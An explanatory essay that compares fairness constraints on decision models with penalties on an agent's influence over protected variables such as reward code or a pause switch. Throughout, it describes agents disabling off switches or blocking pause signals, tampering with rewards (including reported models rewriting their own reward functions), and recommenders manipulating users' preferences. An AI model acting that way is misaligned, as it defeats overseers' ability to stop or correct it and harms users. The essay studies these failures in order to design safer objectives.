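# What Fairness Constraints Teach About Penalizing an Agent's Influence on Protected Variables

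## What do fairness constraints and influence penalties each forbid?

A fairness constraint applies to a model that makes or supports decisions about people. It requires that those decisions not depend, in some stated sense, on a protected attribute such as race or sex. An influence penalty is a term in an artificial agent's training objective that lowers the agent's score when it affects some protected part of its surroundings, such as the program that computes its reward or the switch that pauses it. For some fifteen years, researchers have imposed fairness constraints on models and recorded how they fail, but they have recorded much less about influence penalties. Fairness constraints and influence penalties are both meant to keep one variable from depending on another, so people who design agents may be able to learn from the fairness research. The study of causal influence diagrams (graphs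 of decision problems) provides formal tools for comparing the two, but nobody seems to have compared them result by result.

### Three criteria for a lender

A lender is deciding which loan applications to approve. The protected attribute A is the applicant's group, and the outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The lender's model turns each application into a credit score R, and the lender approves the loan (D = 1) when the score clears a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria for such decisions. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, reduces them to three.

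Independence (demographic parity) requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group, regardless of who would repay. In symbols, this is D ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". For two groups, this means P(D=1 | A=1) = P(D=1 | A=2).

Separation (equalized odds) does take repayment into account. It requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same outcome (D ⊥ A | Y). Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group, and the same holds among those who would default, so error rates match across groups.

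Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R) requires that applicants with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. It is usually applied as calibration within each group, which also requires that a score of 0.7 mean a 70 percent chance of repaying. A lender often gets sufficiency without trying, because a model that predicts repayment well tends towards it. Such a model does not tend towards independence or separation when the groups repay at different rates.

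The invented counts below satisfy independence and fail separation. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 50% |
| Group 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The lender approves half of each group, so independence holds exactly. But it read Group 1's applications carefully and decided Group 2's by coin toss. A creditworthy applicant has an 80 percent chance of a loan in Group 1 and a 50 percent chance in Group 2. A future defaulter has a 5 percent chance in Group 1 and a 50 percent chance in Group 2. *Classification* makes the same point with a company that hires diligently from one group and carelessly from another. The people hired carelessly do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad track record.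 This can happen without anyone intending it, because the company may know one group better or have more data on it.

Separation also has a weakness, because it uses Y to measure who deserves a loan, and recorded outcomes can reflect past injustices. When groups repay at different rates, a lender generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once.

### Where independence constraints came from

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces these criteria to American research on school and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, long before machine learning researchers took them up. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington briefly stated the criterion of zero correlation between a test score and a demographic variable. Zero correlation is generally weaker than independence, but the two are equivalent for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. In 1973 Nancy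 Cole proposed equal true positive rates, one of the two conditions for separation. By the end of the decade the research had faded, with no agreement on which definition to prefer.

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy applied the idea to machine learning in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). A model trained on data where outcomes depend on sex or race will reproduce that dependence in its predictions, so they defined the task as finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough, because other information, such as an address, can act as a proxy for race.

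Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, wrote the requirement into the training objective itself. Leaving out a standard term against overfitting, their model minimizes

(prediction loss) + η · I(D;A)

where η is a number the designer chooses and I(D;A) is the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, estimated from the training sample.

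Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It is defined as I(D;A) = H(D) + H(A) − H(D,A), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable (or a pair of them) in bits. Suppose the lender's two groups are the same size. If it approves half of each, learning an applicant's group tells you nothing about the decision, and the mutual information is 0. If it approves 75 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, it is 1 bit. Mutual information is 0 exactly when the variables are independent, so I(D;A) = 0 is equivalent to demographic parity. It is also symmetric, meaning I(D;A) equals I(A;D), so it doesn't show which variable acts on which. It remains popular in fairness work, and *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, builds on the same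 regularizer to handle several outcome classes and overlapping groups.

Strictly speaking, Kamishima and colleagues use a penalty. The designer sets its weight, η, and accepts whatever dependence remains. A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out every model that breaks it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies hard constraints to a decision maker, such as a bank, that deals with the same population over many rounds. The decision maker maximizes its total expected reward subject to equal approval rates across groups in every round, though the practical algorithm allows a small gap that shrinks as data accumulate.

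### Agents that can reach their own reward

Their bank is already a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns by acting and receiving feedback. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return, G, is the sum of its rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. For the bank, the state is an applicant's features and hidden creditworthiness, and the action is to lend or refuse. The reward is positive for a loan to a qualified applicant, negative for a loan to an unqualified one, and zero for a refusal.

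A program usually computes that reward from sensor data. People may have trained the program on human ratings, and it sits in the same world the agent acts on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on this process. The agent might change the reward function by altering its code or by steering the human feedback that trains it. A biological precedent is a 1950s experiment in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated their pleasure centers until they forgot to eat.

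The agent might instead leave the function alone and corrupt the information that goes into it. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes could disable its vision so that it finds none. This is a form of reward hacking, a wider term that also covers agents that exploit a badly written reward without tampering with the function or its inputs.

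Designers have reason to protect the overseer and people's preferences as well as the reward program. An overseer who can correct or stop the agent is a safeguard against mistakes in the reward, but an agent that earns more when left uncorrected has an incentive to obstruct the overseer. A recommender system rewarded for "likes" can earn them by serving better posts or by changing users' emotional state so that they like more of what they see. Everitt and colleagues cite the second possibility as a hypothesis about existing social media, not as an established fact. An agent that obstructs its overseer or manipulates its users increases its reward without doing the task the designer intended.

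The 2021 claim that current agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering is now out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, without being trained to do so. The models did this in fewer than 1 percent of held-out trials, after a training sequence that the review describes as artificial. But neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

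### Putting a price on influence

The proposal to penalize influence goes back to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to stay out of positions from which it could easily do damage, even if it had no plan to do any. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. They suggested empowerment as a possible measure of influence. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's potential future actions and its potential future state, so an agent locked in a room has less of it than one with the key. Other researchers had used empowerment as a quantity to maximize, but Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing it.

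They added that penalizing empowerment would not quite work as written. A button that cuts the power to a million houses offers two options, press or don't, so it adds at most one bit of empowerment. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum even if nothing important has happened. And a robot could lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, because that removes the option of smashing it later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also objects that the measure can change sharply depending on an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers rewarding empowerment instead, which would discourage irreversible damage but encourage the agent to interfere with other things.

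The general form outlived this particular measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that most later proposals amount to the designer's reward minus λ times a deviation. The deviation is the distance between the state the agent has brought about and a baseline state, the one some default course of events would have produced. Those proposals guard the environment at large. A designer who can name the thing to protect, call it Z, can write something narrower:

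J(π) = E[G] − λ · (measured influence of π on Z)

This objective is expected return minus a penalty for influence, weighted by λ. Here λ corresponds to η in Kamishima and colleagues' objective, return to predictive accuracy, and influence to mutual information. At λ = 0, the agent is free to tamper with Z whenever doing so raises its return. As λ grows, the agent gives up more return to leave Z alone, and past some point its best policy may be to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) describes how training can slide into this "inaction trap". On tasks where every attempt fails, the penalty is often the only learning signal, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting.

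### The pause switch

The formula doesn't specify how to measure influence. Mutual information has a problem as a measure, though its history in fairness makes it seem the obvious choice. A simple case shows the problem. Suppose a warehouse robot has a pause switch, which an operator presses when something looks dangerous. The switch sends a signal to a receiver on the robot, and the robot can block that signal. The protected state, Z, is 1 when a pause signal reaches the robot and 0 when none does. A paused robot moves no boxes and earns no reward, so blocking the signal can increase its reward.

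In a causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another wherever the first can directly affect the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Here, one arrow runs from the hazard to the operator's press and another from the press to Z. An arrow also runs from the hazard to the robot's action D, because the robot sees the hazard too, and another from D to Z, because the robot can block the receiver. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, adds a recipe for computing each variable from its causal parents plus some noise. The graph and the recipe together make a structural causal model, which anyone can run as a simulation.

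With such a model, we can define two different probabilities. The observational probability P(Z=1 | D=slow) is how often a pause came in the recorded times when the robot was moving slowly. The interventional probability P(Z=1 | do(D=slow)) is how often a pause would come if we made the robot move slowly regardless of what it sees and left everything else as it was.

Suppose a hazard is present half the time. The operator presses the switch in 80 percent of hazards and never otherwise, whatever the robot's speed. The robot slows down whenever it sees a hazard and never blocks the signal. In the records, a pause then follows 80 percent of the slow spells and none of the fast ones, which gives 0.61 bits of mutual information between D and Z. But the robot's speed has no effect on the pause. If the robot were forced to move slowly all day or quickly all day, a pause would arrive 40 percent of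 the time either way. Penalizing raw mutual information would mean penalizing this robot for slowing down around hazards. Forcing it to block the receiver would lower the rate of pauses from 40 percent to zero, and that drop is the influence the designer wants to penalize.

The lender's three criteria are observational, so anyone with a table of A, Y, R and D can check them without knowing what causes what. Fairness research also has causal criteria. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) sorts fairness definitions into those that limit the disparities decisions produce and those that limit the protected attribute's effect on decisions, directly or along causal paths.

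The pause switch has a well-known precedent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, a set of small grid-based test environments. In one of them, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. A tile on the direct route has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables this interruption. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 15. The direct route then earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30, while the detour always earns 35. Pressing the button lowers the chance of interruption by 0.5. If influence is measured by that drop, a penalty outweighs the detour's 65-point advantage only when λ exceeds 130.

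Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and they scored agents on this with a second, hidden function. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the test to four language models without explaining the rules. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored about the maximum on the hidden function. It had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it. When it was shut down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

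## Is a ban on influence a fairness constraint with the causal arrow reversed?

In part, it is. A fairness constraint guards against a protected variable, such as an applicant's race, affecting a lender's decision, while an influence penalty guards against a robot's decision affecting a protected variable, such as a pause signal the robot could block. But the main theorem linking fairness to incentives has no exact counterpart for influence, and a constraint that enforces demographic parity on a lender can, when applied to a robot, favor one that disables its own pause switch.

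### Drawing the two problems

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with nodes for decisions, utilities (what the agent tries to maximize) and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before deciding, and every other arrow shows the direction of a causal effect. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one diagram for a fairness problem and one for a safety problem.

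In the fairness problem, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grade. The model takes high school and gender as inputs, and its utility is its accuracy. In this invented cohort, gender has no effect on grades. Race is upstream of the decision through the path race → high school → predicted grade.

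In the safety problem, the posts a recommender system chooses can earn clicks directly or by changing the user's opinions. The protected variable, the user's opinions, is downstream of the system's choice, on the path posts → opinions → clicks. The pause switch has the same structure, with the path action → signal → reward.

### When every optimal decision is unfair

The fairness criterion that suits such diagrams is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. For an applicant with group a and other features x, this means

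P(D_a′ = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_a = d | X = x, A = a)

for every decision d and every other group a′. D_a′ is the decision the applicant would have received if their group had been a′. To compute it, we first infer the applicant's unobserved background factors from x and a. We then set the group to a′ in the causal model and recompute everything downstream of it, keeping the background factors as they were.

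Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let the preference for red be X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 otherwise. An insurer that prices on X alone charges a driver of that race more than it would charge the same driver with A = 0. An insurer that also knows A can compute X − A = U, which race does not affect, and price on that instead. Hiding race from the insurer therefore makes its prices unfair. In general, a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

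*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treats the two criteria as nearly the same. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that neither implies the other. Suppose a lender ranks applicants within their own group and approves the top half of each. Approval rates are equal, but the rule is counterfactually fair only if an applicant who ranks high in one group would also have ranked high in the other. No data can settle that, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Conversely, a decision can be counterfactually fair and still violate demographic parity if the attribute is correlated with the lender's inputs for some reason other than its effect on them.

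*Agent Incentives* uses the concept of a response incentive to determine whether a model trained for accuracy will end up unfair in this sense. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

We can test for a response incentive graphically. We first delete each arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information about utility, given everything else the agent observes. We then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Some choice of numbers for the diagram produces a response incentive if and only if such a path remains. In the grade example, the deletion step removes the arrow from gender but leaves the path from race through high school. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the model.

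Everitt, Carey and colleagues then prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the protected attribute has a response incentive. If it has none, some optimal policy would make the same decision about an applicant whatever their group, so that policy is counterfactually fair.

The other half of the proof shows that if an optimal policy is fair, there is no response incentive. A fair policy may pick among decisions at random, so an applicant could get a different result in the counterfactual world by chance. But fairness ensures that the set of decisions the policy might make is the same in both worlds. We can therefore put all decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that always takes the earliest one in that set. This new policy never responds to the attribute, and it is still optimal because an optimal policy randomizes only among equally good decisions.

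The theorem describes what optimization rewards, so we can use it to reject a training setup before training a model. But a setup that passes can still produce an unfair model. For example, the grade model has no incentive to respond to gender, though it does observe gender and could still use it if badly trained. Some critics also think counterfactual fairness counts too many decisions as unfair. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of race affecting a prediction of accident risk only through the driver's address, which some would consider reasonable to use.

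### When an agent gains by way of a variable

For variables downstream of the decision, *Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain it by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the copy that works through X changes the agent's expected utility, X has an instrumental control incentive. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

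E[U_X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision d. Here X_d is the value X would have taken under d, and U_X_d is the utility that results when X takes that value and the agent's decision otherwise stays as it was.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for an hour's work and nothing for an hour spent paused, and the operator sends a pause signal in half of all hours. The optimal policy is to block the signal, which earns 10 points an hour. If the policy stays the same but Z, the pause signal, takes the value it would have had if the robot had left its receiver alone, the average falls to 5 points. The robot gains 5 points an hour through Z, so Z has an instrumental control incentive. The graphical test requires only a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility.

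The analogy holds in only one direction. If a variable has an instrumental control incentive, every optimal policy influences it, because an agent cannot gain through a variable it does not affect. The converse fails because every optimal policy may also influence a variable that has no bearing on utility, and such a variable has no instrumental control incentive.

Carey (2024) fills this gap in the thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. It includes an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which adds a separate "impact incentive". The designer chooses a baseline policy and a distance measure. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it, on average, more than some threshold away from its value under the baseline policy. The graphical test requires both the variable and a utility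 to be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not lead to the utility. For example, the videos that change users' opinions may be the ones they would have clicked anyway, so the recommender changes opinions without gaining from the change.

Carey also points out that an impact penalty creates a control incentive of its own. The penalty lowers the agent's utility when Z departs from its baseline, so the agent has a reason to control Z. A recommender penalized for changes in users' political opinions might suppress posts by extremist creators to keep those opinions at their baseline. Carey thinks a penalty is appropriate when a designer knows what value the variable should have and wants the agent to defend that value. But if the robot's work led the operator to press the pause switch more often than under the baseline, a penalty would give the robot a reason to block the extra signals.

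### A constraint on what actions reveal

Demographic parity has been carried over to agents in a more literal way. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, train an agent to maximize its total reward subject to

I(a_t; u_t) < ε_t at every time step t

where a_t is the action, u_t is a sensitive part of the state, such as an employee's medical condition, and ε_t is a limit the designer sets. In practice, they subtract the mutual information from the reward with a penalty weight. The goal is privacy. Someone who sees one action should learn little about the sensitive state, even if they know the policy exactly. Cundy and Ermon prove that when an episode has a single step and the action is a yes-or-no classification, their constraint is the demographic parity constraint in its mutual-information form. They doubt, however,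 that the longer version makes sense as a definition of fairness.

In their first experiment, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The server that matches the owner's internet address earns 1 point and the others earn 0.5, so the best choice reveals the address. The assistant can also use one step, which earns nothing, to set up a virtual private network (VPN), after which every server earns 0.9. Over ten steps, the unconstrained policy earns 10 points and reveals 1.99 of a possible 2 bits about the address. The constrained policy sets up the VPN first and then always uses the same server. It earns 8.1 points and reveals 0.007 bits. A method based on differential privacy, which adds noise to the agent's estimates of how good each action is, did worse on both measures. At its noisiest setting, it earned 7.5 points and revealed 0.16 bits.

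In a second task, the agent pushes a particle towards the center of a plane while hiding one of the particle's two coordinates. The constrained agent let the particle wander further along the hidden coordinate and received less reward. The mutual information fell to zero when measured with the bell-curve assumption used in training, but a more flexible estimate rose late in the episode.

In a delivery task, the constraint limited what the agent's action revealed only on the step where it was applied. Customers belong to one of two groups that start in different places, and the agent moves a service center to follow them. With a heavy penalty on the first step only, the agent moved the center the same way for both groups, even though this took it further from one of them. On the next step, which had no penalty, its action revealed a lot about the group. A variant that needs no model of the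 environment reduced the information whole episodes revealed about the group only from about 0.65 to 0.5 bits.

Cundy and Ermon also simulated food assistance using census records for 5,304 households in Washington, D.C., with race as the sensitive variable. The unconstrained policy gave aid only to households below the poverty line. The constrained policy gave aid partly at random, which removed the mutual information between aid and race without greatly changing the final distribution of incomes.

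All these experiments limit what an action reveals about a state, but not how the action affects that state. The VPN result depends on the agent changing its circumstances so that its later actions no longer need to vary with the address. Cundy and Ermon count this as a strength. A scheduling program, for instance, might buy equipment that lets employees work any shift regardless of their medical condition. But an agent could also lower the mutual information by holding the sensitive state itself at a single value, which for a pause signal would mean disabling the switch.

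### Two robots and a pause switch

Suppose the operator now sends a pause signal in half of all minutes, at random. An obedient robot pauses whenever a signal arrives and otherwise keeps moving. A tampering robot disables its receiver at the start of every minute, so no signal ever arrives.

For the obedient robot, half the minutes have a signal and a pause, and the other half have neither. The entropies H(D), H(Z) and H(D,Z) are all 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share. But the obedient robot, like the robot that slowed down around hazards, has no influence on the signal, which would arrive in half of all minutes whatever we forced the robot to do.

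The tampering robot always takes the same action, and Z is always 0. Neither variable has any uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Yet this robot completely controls whether a signal can get through. If we forced it to leave the receiver alone, signals would arrive half the time.

One possible repair is to order the variables in time and count only the information an action carries about later signals. This avoids penalizing the obedient robot, because its pause comes after the signal that prompted it and carries no information about the next one, since signals are random. But it also fails to penalize the tampering robot, because an action that never varies carries no information about anything.

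| | Mutual information, same minute | Mutual information, action and later signal | Chance of a signal under each forced action | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient robot | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% if it pauses, 50% if it moves | 0 |
| Tampering robot | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% if it disables the receiver, 50% if it leaves it alone | 0.5 |

Comparing interventions gives the right answer for both robots. Relying on time order is a fragile fix, even for the obedient robot. If each minute's signal had a 90 percent chance of repeating the previous one, a pause would carry 0.53 bits of information about the next signal even though it doesn't affect that signal.

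The problem comes from computing mutual information on actions the agent chose for itself, not from the measure itself. If an experimenter chose between the two actions by flipping a coin, the mutual information between the action and the later signal would be 0 bits for the obedient robot and 0.31 bits for the tampering one.

The tampering robot is like a lender whose rule would refuse everyone in Group 2, but who has only received applications from Group 1. The lender's records show no dependence on group. Such cases are rare because applicants differ in race and sex whatever the lender does, so the records usually contain the variation that an observational test needs. When the arrow is reversed, the cause is the agent's own action, and training can remove the variation by settling on a single action. This contrast is not in any of these papers, but it follows from which variable is the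 cause.

### Dependence, influence and incentive

A designer who wants to protect Z could forbid dependence, influence, or the incentive to influence. Forbidding dependence requires I(D;Z) = 0. Forbidding influence requires P(Z | do(D = d)) to be the same for every action d. Forbidding the incentive requires an objective under which the agent cannot gain by influencing Z.

A ban on dependence would be a mistake for a pause switch, because it would forbid the robot to pause when told. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that we want an agent to respond to commands such as a request to switch off, while we often want hiring decisions not to respond to gender. A response incentive is therefore desirable when the variable is an operator's signal, even though it is a warning sign when the variable is race.

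A ban on influence allows the robot to obey and forbids it to tamper, but it can also forbid good work. A robot that clears spills off the warehouse floor gives the operator fewer reasons to press the switch. This lowers the chance of a pause, just as blocking the receiver does, so a penalty on influence applies to both.

Removing the incentive is less restrictive. A path-specific objective, for example, gives the agent no credit for effects that pass through Z. The robot then gains nothing from fewer pauses, though it may still cause them as a side effect. For the recommender, *Agent Incentives* suggests a reward based on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would earn the recommender nothing.

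However, it can be hard to tell whether an incentive is present. The graphical tests need a correct diagram, and they show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The answer can also depend on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey's example is a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. The program as a whole can have an incentive to control the future state, but if we count only the part that picks the action as the agent, the incentive disappears from the diagram, even though the program behaves the same way.

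### What a classifier cannot change

A lender cannot change an applicant's race, so to reduce the mutual information between its decisions and race for a given pool of applicants, it must change its decisions. An agent that can control the protected variable Z can instead hold Z at one value. The entropy of Z is then zero, and so is the mutual information, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. Such an agent can therefore tamper with Z to satisfy a constraint that is safe to impose on a lender.

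An agent also has more control over the data than a lender does. A lender affects its records somewhat, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it doesn't decide which group its applicants belong to. The tampering robot determines both its actions and the signals in its log. The log contains no minute in which the receiver was working, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a signal would have arrived. Measuring this robot's influence requires either an experiment or a causal model built from other evidence.

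In one way, though, influence is easier to study than unfairness. A designer can put a robot in a test warehouse, force it to take each action in turn and count the signals, whereas nobody can change an applicant's race and rerun their life. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness first requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. The warehouse test measures only average influence, and can't show what the signal would have been in a particular minute had the robot acted differently. That is as untestable as an applicant's life in another group. Carey notes that an impact measure can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of outcomes under two policies, which experiments can estimate.

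## How can an agent be trained not to influence a protected part of its environment?

A designer who can measure a robot's influence on its pause switch still has to build that measurement into training. The most direct way is to subtract a penalty for influence from the reward. The designer can also calculate the reward as if the protected state had never changed, so that the robot gets no reward for changing it. A third option is to change how the robot gets its feedback, so that it no longer benefits from tampering.

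### Penalizing lost options

Most penalties measure how far the agent has deviated from a baseline state. One simple measure is how hard it is to get back to that state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* shows that this measure fails in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Whether the agent pushes the box into a corner or moves it aside, it can't restore the exact starting state. Both actions therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route, which leaves the box stuck in the corner.

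Relative reachability instead measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all n possible states x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ times d.

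Suppose a warehouse robot could reach 100 states from the baseline, which are all the states the warehouse has. If it wedges a crate into a corner and loses access to 40 states, the deviation is 0.4. If it slides the crate aside and loses access to 5, the deviation is 0.05. In the box gridworld, agents with this penalty took the safe route. The exact calculation is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld because it compares every pair of states.

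The formula counts only losses, so it does not penalize a robot for blocking a pause signal. Blocking the signal lets the robot reach more states than it could if it were paused. In a gridworld with an off switch, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was to do nothing throughout the episode. Agents penalized for any increase or decrease did not disable it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also penalize changes in both directions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary goals besides its real task. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could expect from that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, written ∅:

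PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by it keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty.

Comparing Q-values can understate delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and each step's delay multiplies the value of a point by 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The robot will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now gives a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the Q-value measures what the robot would earn if it pursued the auxiliary goal from the next step on, and it could still disable the switch then. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1 point. Turner and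 colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice before comparing the Q-values. By then the robot is on only in the simulation where it disabled the switch, so the penalty is about 250 points.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, where an agent could cause side effects such as wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. With the simulated steps, the method passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed two, including the off-switch test. A version of their own method that penalized only decreases also failed the off-switch test. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others.

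Random goals suit a designer who doesn't know what needs protecting. A designer who wants to protect a particular variable Z can choose auxiliary goals that depend on it, such as staying switched on. If none of the goals depends on Z, even indirectly, the agent can change Z without penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjusts λ during deployment to hold the rate of undesirable outcomes at a chosen level.

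### Penalizing shifts in preferences

When some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender system can gain by changing what its users like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a penalty for such changes. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item as another list, x_t. The user's engagement with the item is x_t · u_t, the sum of the products of matching entries.

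Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the first step is to train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model predicts each user's next preferences, and the designer can use it to simulate how users would change under a new recommender. The designer then picks some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preferences that seem unlikely to be harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two. One is no change at all from the initial preferences, u_0. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call the natural shift. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

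D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

This is how much more the recommended items appeal to users as they are now than they would have appealed to users who had changed only in the safe way. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement, and then multiplying by three, gives the objective they used in their experiments:

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t + x_t · u_0 + x_t · u_t^natural]

The recommender thus has to choose items that would also have suited the users it started with.

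They tested this on simulated users, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. Without a penalty, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning earned 7.49 in engagement, but the same items would have scored −0.08 under users' initial preferences and −1.09 under their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Results were similar when they trained the recommender on the learned model of users, which is all a real company would have. It is unknown whether the method would work on real people, because their preferences may change in more complicated ways.

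The penalty weakens the incentive to change preferences without removing it. Actual engagement is still one of the three terms, so the recommender still gains when users come to like what it shows them. D is negative when a shift makes users like the recommended items less than before, so it penalizes only shifts that make them like those items more. If the designer dropped the first term, the recommender would be rewarded only for items that suit the users' initial or natural preferences, which is close to a path-specific objective.

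### Giving no credit for effects through Z

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a formula for the path-specific objective. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the course Z would have taken after the default action. The calculation has three steps:

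1. Estimate how Z would develop if the agent took the default action.
2. Simulate the rest of the environment under the action the agent is considering, but put the estimated values of Z wherever Z affects anything.
3. Add up the rewards in this simulation, and train the agent to maximize the total.

In the causal influence diagram of this simulation, no path of arrows leads from the agent's decision to Z, so Z can't lie on a path from the decision to the reward. By the graphical test for control incentives, the agent therefore has no incentive to control Z, even though nothing is subtracted from the reward. Some fairness definitions similarly rule out a protected attribute's effect on a decision along some causal paths and allow it along others.

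The simulation needs values for Z, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get them:

- **Policy baseline.** The designer picks a trustworthy policy and simulates how Z would develop under it. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of the whole system.
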